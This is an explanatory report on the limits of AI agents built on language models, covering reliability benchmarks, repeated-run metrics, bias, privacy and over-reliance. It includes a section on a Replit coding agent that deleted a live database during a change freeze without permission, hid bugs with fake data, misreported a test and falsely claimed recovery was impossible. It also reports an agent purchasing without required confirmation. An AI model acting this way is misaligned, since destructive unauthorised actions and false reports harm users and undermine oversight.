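# Limits of generative AI in agentic systems: reliability, learning, bias, privacy and over-reliance

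## How agents are built on generative models, and where the five limits enter

An AI agent is a computer program in which a generative model, now mostly a large language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can search the web, send an email, edit a file or buy a ticket, and it continues until it finishes or abandons the task. Agents have the weaknesses of the models inside them, and there is substantial research on five of these. Results vary between runs and are sometimes false. The system learns little from experience once it is in use. Its decisions can treat people unequally by race, gender or another group. It can expose personal data, and people rely on it when they should check its work. Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, pooled 28 literature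 reviews and research agendas and found unreliability, bias, skill erosion and privacy among the recurring problems. Their summary omits weak learning, probably because it matters little in a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, include it among the open problems of agents, because memory and self-monitoring are still too rudimentary for agents to learn much from past outcomes.

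Agents became a mass consumer product in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). It had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada after a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though internal data from a few weeks after the launch, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed just over 3 million users giving it at least one prompt a week. In December OpenAI opened its competing agents, Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers. Dots can browse, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

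### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply x₁, x₂, …, xₙ to a prompt c is therefore a product:

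p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Further training on human feedback shifts the probabilities towards answers that people prefer. After release the weights normally stay fixed, so conversations with customers don't change them. The model produces answers by sampling from the probabilities, without looking up facts. Sampling nearly always gives the right answer when the training text made it very probable, but when the text contained little on the subject, it still gives an equally fluent answer.

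To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in a program called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent. The harness combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model's output is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message without a tool call.

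A model's context is the text it can read at a given moment, and a single length limit covers both input and output. Codex resends the history with each request, so the prompt keeps growing. When the prompt passes a threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, and any detail left out is lost for the rest of the task. Many harnesses also keep a persistent memory of notes, records or files, which they add to the context of later tasks.

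*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a division of labour in which the generative model proposes actions and the rest of the system validates, executes, bounds and records them. Nowaczyk concluded that reliability depends above all on architecture. That emphasis is contestable, and a small example helps show how far it holds.

### One flight change, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks like moving an airline customer's flight from Friday to Saturday. The test includes a fictional airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, a written policy, thirteen tools and a second language model that plays the customer.

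The harness puts the policy, the tool list and the customer's message into the context. The model first outputs a call to the tool that retrieves the reservation. The harness runs the call and returns a record showing the names, dates, payment method and a basic economy fare. The policy does not allow flight changes on basic economy tickets, so the agent has to refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook instead. It searches for Saturday flights and chooses one. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor test, requires the agent to list the details of any action that changes a booking and obtain an explicit "yes" from the user before taking it. After the "yes", the model outputs the calls that cancel the old reservation and create the new one, the database changes, and the agent sends the customer a final message.

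The model generates that closing message the same way it generates all its other text. The message is usually accurate because the tool results are in the context, but nothing in the loop ensures that it matches the database.

### Where each limit enters

Agents are unreliable partly because generative models sample their output at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. Dignum and Dignum gave the hypothetical example of an agent that books flights to a conference. One time it picks a return flight after the last session, and the next time it picks one on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. The next section covers measurements of how often agents get the same task right on every run. Agents are also unreliable because they guess, and some wrong guesses are harder to catch than others. In the airline test, using a payment method that is missing from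 the customer's profile triggers an error message, and the agent can recover. But the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for from the policy, based on membership tier and cabin class, and the booking tool does not check that number against the policy.

Those two cases also show the limits of Nowaczyk's point. A harness can block an action that breaks a coded rule, but it is much less able to stop one that is allowed but wrong, such as a valid booking for the wrong Saturday.

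Learning is limited because the model's weights do not change while the agent is in use. If the agent misreads the basic economy rule on Monday and a supervisor corrects it, the model still has the same weights on Tuesday. The agent will apply the correction later only if the harness saved it to persistent memory and retrieves it when it is relevant. The operator could instead train the model further, but this risks damaging abilities it already has, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

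Bias can enter through the model's weights, which hold the patterns of the training text, including its associations between names, groups and traits. The customer's name is in the context along with the fare, and it can shift the probabilities of the agent's outputs without appearing in its stated reasons. When the agent chooses, a slight preference becomes an outcome, such as which flight it lists first or whose request for compensation it grants. The policy in *τ²-Bench* partly prevents this by forbidding subjective recommendations. A personal agent can't work under that rule, because people buy it to recommend and choose.

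Privacy risks arise because an agent reads personal records to do its work. To change one flight, it reads a whole reservation, and anything in the context can end up in a later message or tool call. Much of this disclosure is proper, since the airline needs the passenger's name. On the view known as contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is proper depends on the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. Consumer agents see far more than an airline's agent does. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, noted that both products can access emails, logins and calendar events. Persistent memory extends the exposure from one task to all later ones. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, counted stored memory and tool credentials among the things that distinguish agents from models that only answer, and noted that stronger memory can make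 an agent more effective while also raising the privacy risk.

Over-reliance, the last of the five limits, concerns the person who types "yes". The confirmation step protects customers only if they read the details and would notice that the date is wrong. Someone who has approved forty correct bookings has little reason to read the forty-first closely. The step can also fail when the user is attentive. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's earlier agent Operator made a purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to obtain.

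### When a wrong sentence becomes a wrong action

If a chatbot misstates a baggage allowance, the customer can still look it up, but an agent that enters the same wrong number into a booking tool charges somebody money. Dignum and Dignum argued that for this reason a wrong action is often worse than no action. When an agent gets stuck, it asks the user, who resolves the problem immediately. If it acts wrongly instead, it carries on, and other programs may build on the result. The user may notice only many steps later, when somebody has to work out which steps to undo.

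Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, a twenty-step task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This figure is only a rough guide, because real agents do repair some of their mistakes. But Qi and colleagues observed that a minor early error can also cascade, because later steps rely on it.

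*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) starts from the standard engineering definition, under which a system is reliable if it performs its required functions under stated conditions for a specified period. An airline can write down these functions and conditions for its old booking software, but nobody can list them all for an agent that accepts any request in plain language. This also makes it harder to gather evidence that the agent is reliable.

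### What users and the public worry about

The largest body of testimony comes from Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study that Saffron Huang and colleagues published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude-based classifiers sorted the answers, and one interview could count towards several concerns.

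| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Human autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Bias and discrimination | about 5% |

Unreliability ranked first among the concerns. In a wider count of everything people raised in the interviews, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of them had experienced it themselves. Fewer than half of the 17% who mentioned cognitive atrophy had seen it firsthand.

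The sample and the interviews limit what one can conclude. The participants were active users of one company's product who had found it worth keeping, and the interviewer asked them about hopes before concerns. The interviews also covered AI in general and took place months before Muse and Dots existed. The low figure for bias calls for particular caution because a user who can spot a false citation can hardly tell from one answer that someone with a different name would have received a better one.

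Anthropic (2026) used a different method and found a different order. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* reports a weighted survey of 51,993 Americans, many of them non-users, who marked their worries on a fixed list of 20 harms. Job loss led with 64%, followed by cognitive dependency with 56% and misinformation with 52%. People who worried about dependency reported less reliance on AI. About a fifth of them said that losing access to AI tomorrow would seriously disrupt them, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried about dependency.

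### How researchers gather evidence, and how fast it ages

To measure how often agents fail, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of fixed tasks with automatic scoring. In the airline test, a run counts as a success if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information. This method is inexpensive, repeatable and requires no human judgement in scoring, but it has limitations, which Yao and colleagues acknowledged. An agent that makes the right change without asking for confirmation breaks the policy and can still get full marks. They also rewrote the simulated customers' instructions until each task allowed only one outcome, whereas real customers are often vague. Rabanser and colleagues stressed that an average score does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random, or a formatting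 slip from a deleted file. Dignum and Dignum went further and held that the field has no agreed methods for assessing agents.

Audits are better for detecting bias. The auditor submits cases that are identical except for one detail, such as a name, and compares the decisions. A difference across many pairs shows that the detail affected that model's decisions under those instructions. It does not show how many employers or airlines use such a setup, or whether a human reviewer would have corrected the result. For effects on people, such as lost skills or misplaced trust, the strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without the system. These trials can establish cause, but usually only for a narrow group over a short time, and they take so long that the model studied may be out of date by publication.

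Incidents are the only evidence here that comes directly from real use with real losses. One incident proves that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody counts the runs where nothing goes wrong. The account also often comes from the harmed customer or the vendor, and both have something at stake.

These findings all age, some of them quickly. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then among the best models available, completed about 35% of the airline tasks. In *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (November 2026), Wang, Zhang and Liu ran Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion weights, on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench* as a baseline for a study of computing costs. It completed 50%. The two tests are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the 2024 figure is far out of date as a measure of the state of the art. Other findings may last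 longer. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability, measured separately from average success, had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Their models, too, are older than the ones that ran Dots in December 2026.

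## Running the same task many times: how often agents succeed every time

A success rate of 60% can describe two different agents. One always completes the same six tasks out of ten and fails the other four. The other has a 60% chance of completing each task, so nobody can predict which attempts will fail. Researchers run every task several times to tell the two apart.

### Counting successes over repeated runs

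The most common measure, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can test ten versions of a function and keep one that works, while pass^k matters to an airline that wants all ten customers with the same request to be treated correctly.

To estimate these chances, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, the standard estimates for one task are:

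pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Of all possible groups of k runs, the first formula gives the share with at least one success, and the second gives the share in which every run succeeded. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. A simpler estimate of pass^k raises the observed success rate to the kth power, (c/n)^k. It is slightly too high, but it can still distinguish between agents that the exact formula scores at zero. For example, an agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 runs gets a pass^20 of 0 by the exact formula and 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, by the simpler one.

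Rabanser and colleagues added a measure that disregards whether the agent is right. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half the runs succeed. The two agents from the opening example, each with ten tasks, compare as follows:

| Measure | Always solves the same 6 of 10 tasks | Solves any task with chance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
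| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every task also gets a consistency of 1, so the measure is of little use without the success rate. It also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when each task is run only a few times. With five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04, because chance often produces four or five identical results out of five.

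### How errors multiply within one long task

Similar arithmetic applies to the steps within a single run. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent repairs no mistakes, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it would have to fail at no more than about one step in 950.

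The formula is often too pessimistic because agents repair some mistakes and their errors cluster rather than occurring independently at each step. For example, if an agent makes no errors on nine tasks in ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth, it still averages 99% success per step and completes 91% of 20-step tasks.

A single rate per step also hides the rare steps at which an agent nearly always goes wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 data-analysis tasks from industrial quality control. Each task contains checks that determine whether the next analysis makes sense. For example, if a measuring gauge isn't precise enough, conclusions from its readings are invalid and the agent should stop or change course. Agents took the right next step 92% of the time when a check passed, but only 19% of the time when it failed. In 201 of the 272 failed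 checks where agents had reported the correct diagnostic values, they still took the wrong next step.

The 19% figure somewhat understates the quality of the agents' reports, because a forbidden calculation counted as an error even if the agent then left it out of its conclusions. Experts who reviewed a sample of the reports estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of failed checks (interval 31% to 61%). Telling the agents they could stop had mixed effects. The top-ranked agent's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on failed checks but fell from 82% to 67% on passed checks.

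### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from average success. Their framework, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, splits reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times |
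| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Compare accuracy with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Have a language model review the record of the run |

Calibration, AUROC and the Brier score measure predictability. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and is right on 70% of them has perfect calibration, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and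 it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures.

The 15 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to mid-2026 releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team gave them 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 because an earlier review had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys. Wrong answer keys distort measures of calibration as well as accuracy, because they make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Calibration improved noticeably on the clean tasks.

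The slight overall gain in reliability came mostly from the airline tasks, with barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low throughout. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computation they used varied widely.

Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could still lower their accuracy. The newest models lost little accuracy from rewording on the airline tasks, while several dropped markedly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that the airline's tools permit only a few valid sequences of calls, which limits the effect of a misreading. On the open web, a slightly different reading of an instruction can lead to an entirely different search.

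Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models. AUROC improved on the airline tasks but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. On GAIA, newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but no better at identifying the tasks they had failed. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than small ones, but often less consistent. The team's explanation is that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and varies among them, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

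The study is limited to two benchmarks with one harness each, and a language model judged safety. With 26 airline tasks, the standard error of an average score can reach about ten percentage points. The metrics are also less independent of accuracy than the paper claims. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence gets a Brier-based score of 0.76 out of 1, while one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% gets 0.95, even though it is no better at spotting its own failures. This bias should have pushed measured reliability up as accuracy rose, which makes the small gains more striking.

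Rabanser and colleagues defended studying reliability separately against the more basic objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agreed that an agent with 100% accuracy always succeeds and can truthfully report full confidence, but replied that current agents are far from this and that harder benchmarks keep replacing the ones that models master. Until agents get there, they argued, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly, because one fails on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can find and fix while the other fails on different tasks each time. They also granted that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas on every run.

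### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

That reply depends on whether models with equal accuracy really differ that much. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm, all with invented companies and customers. As in τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated user under a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the one correct result and rejects the run if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

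| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

The pass^20 column uses the simpler estimate, so most of its figures are a little higher than the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5's figure appears to be the exact share, 241 of 507.

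Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on almost half of the tasks. If every task were equally hard for it, each run would have a 66.5% chance of passing, and the model would pass all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰). The results differ because some tasks are much harder for this model than others. It passed 241 tasks every time, 160 some of the time and 106 never. One run did not influence the next, since each started from a fresh copy of the database.

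OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have almost the same pass@1 but differ greatly in consistency. GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 sometimes passed and sometimes failed on four fifths of them. Kimi-K3 failed every time on only 31 tasks, so it must have passed, at least once, at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra never did. Those tasks are possible, but something in GPT-6 Astra's approach makes it fail them every time. This is good evidence for the reply to the redundancy objection. GPT-5.4 is further evidence, because it passed barely half as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra in all 20 runs, even though its average is seven points higher.

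Whether fixed or scattered failures are preferable depends on the systems and people around the agent. A company can find fixed failures by testing and send those requests elsewhere. It can retry scattered failures, but this helps only if somebody can tell that the first run failed. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and closed the conversation normally, and in 67%, its last tool call had also returned no error. These failures were detectable because Thinkingbox included the correct final database, which no company has for a live request.

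They also sorted the failures by type. On average, 80% involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. These results are less informative because their rules assigned this label first whenever it applied, so it also covers failures with other contributing causes.

The headline numbers also have limits. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the program did not check what the agent told the user, so an agent could make the right change, misdescribe it and still pass. The tasks exclude requests with several defensible outcomes, which are common at real support desks. The simulated user phrased its replies differently from run to run, so some of the variation comes from the simulated user. Two language models audited these replies and flagged 6.3% as contradicting the simulated user's instructions or adding unsupported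 facts, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags.

### Everyday tasks and the newest models

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) report the newest repeated-run figures in *ShellBench*. Between 7 November and 2 December 2026, they made 84,600 attempts with 19 models in five harnesses, three for each combination of task and settings. An earlier November edition covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. The 100 tasks follow patterns in more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants, and most start from a folder of about 190 files, some outdated or contradictory. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety.

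Across all models, 42.9% of single attempts passed. When a model attempted a task three times, at least one attempt passed in 59.9% of cases and all three passed in 26.5%. The last column of the next table gives the pass^3 each model would have if every task were equally hard for it.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24% |
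| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 20% |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 10% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 1% |

Failures concentrate in particular tasks here too. But the ranking by pass^3 is close to the ranking by pass@1, with only small reversals, such as the one between Claude Opus 5.5 and Tencent's Hy4. The objection that reliability follows from capability therefore looks stronger here than it does on Thinkingbox's evidence. However, three attempts are a much weaker test of reliability than twenty. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task passes it three times in a row 73% of the time, and twenty times in a row only 12% of the time.

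The low pass rates partly reflect strict marking. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant from conflicting records and name the files that settled the choice. The agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220, and 518 attempts failed only because they did not name the required files. Some users would not mind that omission, but other failures matter more. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% broke a safety criterion, for instance by exposing private details.

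Grading also adds variation. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, judged 90 of the 100 tasks, and its decisions on individual criteria matched the human label in 89.9% of 278 sampled cases. Grading errors affect pass^3 more than pass@1. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good attempts, an agent that succeeds on all three attempts gets credit for all three only 86% of the time.

Comparing the five harnesses helps test Nowaczyk's view that reliability depends above all on architecture. Over the 18 models that ran in every harness, the typical gap was 47.9 points between the best and worst model and 8.3 points between the best and worst harness. Among the five strongest models, the harness gap was larger, at 9.6 points against 7.9. The choice of harness also affected repeatability. GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts 54.7% of the time in Codex and 37.7% in Claude Code. The model therefore matters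 more than the harness when the candidates differ widely in strength, but the two matter about equally among the best models. Koc and colleagues could not tell which part of a harness made the difference, because prompts, tools and software all changed together.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. This result concerns quality rather than repeatability, but an agent can perform consistently and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

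### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that relays them. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had reached 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. The 50% horizon grew by about half and the 80% horizon by a quarter, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend.

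These two horizons give a rough check on whether fatal errors occur at a constant rate. If a model made them at the same rate in every minute of every task, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, well above the reported 25. Failures clustered in certain tasks could produce this gap, because the model would fail early on those tasks and complete others even when they are long. The 80% horizon also does not measure consistency across repeated attempts, as pass^k does. A model that succeeds on 80% of 25-minute tasks may complete four fifths of them every time and the rest never.

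The GPT-5 horizons no longer show what the latest models can do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model still occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. High success rates are especially hard to establish, because showing that a model succeeds 99% of the time on week-long tasks would require hundreds of such tasks and someone to check each result.

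### Why identical runs differ, and what makes them more alike

The most obvious source of variation is the random draw of each token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same input always produces the same output.

In practice it often doesn't. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Every later token depends on that choice, so one run may search for a flight while the other asks the customer a question.

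Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so that any variation they saw in those models would come from rounding and similar effects. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had no such setting, so the team ran them at their defaults. The team noted that testing at zero temperature may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use, where a higher temperature sometimes gives better accuracy. An agent's surroundings also vary, since web pages change between runs and customers phrase the same request in different ways.

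Engineers can reduce this variation by making the arithmetic independent of batch size, though this usually slows the model down, and by lowering the temperature where it doesn't hurt accuracy. They can also give the agent fewer choices, which may be why agents were more consistent with the airline's fixed set of tools than on the open web. More computation per task tends to raise the average score. In ShellBench, 18 of 19 models did better at their highest effort setting than at their lowest, and GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. None of these measures helps with tasks that an agent fails every time, which need different instructions, better tools or a different model.

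Another option is to run the agent several times and take the majority result. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success and the successful runs agree, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the majority is right 68% of the time. If it is 40% and the failed runs also agree with one another, voting lowers the success rate from 40% to 32%, because it favors the most common result whether or not it is correct. The vote also has to happen before the agent acts, because some actions, such as canceling a booking, can only be done once.

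## An agent that deleted a database and misreported it

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on changes, and then gave him false information about whether he could recover it. Lemkin posted about it on X as it happened, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Much of the account therefore does not depend on what the agent wrote.

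### Nine days with Replit's agent

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs. He was trying "vibe coding", which means describing an application in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. He enjoyed it at first, and in three and a half days he spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that, before the deletion, he found the agent had been using fake data and fake reports to hide bugs. It had also misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check of one part of a program.

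The agent had a written directive to make no more changes without explicit permission. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces the posts in which Lemkin described what followed. The agent admitted running "npm run db:push" without asking. Developers normally use a command of that name to make a database's structure match the program's code. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

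Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit had started to separate development databases from production databases, which hold an application's live data. It would also make the agent search Replit's documentation, and it was building a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. According to SaaStr, a single database had served for both testing and live use without Lemkin's team knowing. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Also on 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds.

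Accounts differ on the context of Lemkin's much-repeated statement that he told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do something. The Register connects it with a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created, while SaaStr connects it with code changes during the freeze. Neither says that he warned the agent eleven times against deleting the database.

### What the agent wrote about itself

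Masad's statement establishes the deletion, and the successful rollback proves that the agent's statement about recovery was false. Other details come only from the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that the agent's replies included the usual figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The replies also included the explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, which SaaStr later repeated as fact.

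That explanation is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command. The model generated it afterwards from a context that included the deletion and an angry customer asking for reasons. A remorseful confession is a likely continuation of such a conversation, whatever produced the earlier tool call. The query results may have been empty, which a log could confirm, but a log could not show that the agent panicked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' stated reasoning did not match what drove their actions.

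Lemkin also said that the agent lied, which would require it to have some representation of the truth and then contradict it. The agent probably made a plausible guess about rollback, which is a simpler explanation than lying. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes, but Masad said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. The false test report is harder to explain this way, because if the agent ran the test, the result was in its context. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the agent ran it.

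Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claims instead of relying on them.

### Why models guess when they don't know

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of such guesses in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

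Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compared producing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and the other half are errors picked at random. The model can take this test if an examiner counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The team proved that

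error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when recognising − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 1/364. If the model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it gets about half the recognition test wrong, and the formula implies that nearly all the birthdays it generates are false.

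This holds even if the training text contains no errors. Where facts follow no pattern, the model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appeared only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, a model that has only been pretrained should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not account for prompts or "I don't know" answers.

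Later training could teach the model to abstain when uncertain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. A model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain, so developers who optimise for these rankings will favour guessing.

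Kalai and colleagues proposed changing the marking of the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised tests for hallucination, the field's name for confident falsehoods. The examiner would announce a confidence threshold t, award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

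which is positive only if p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.50 | 0 |

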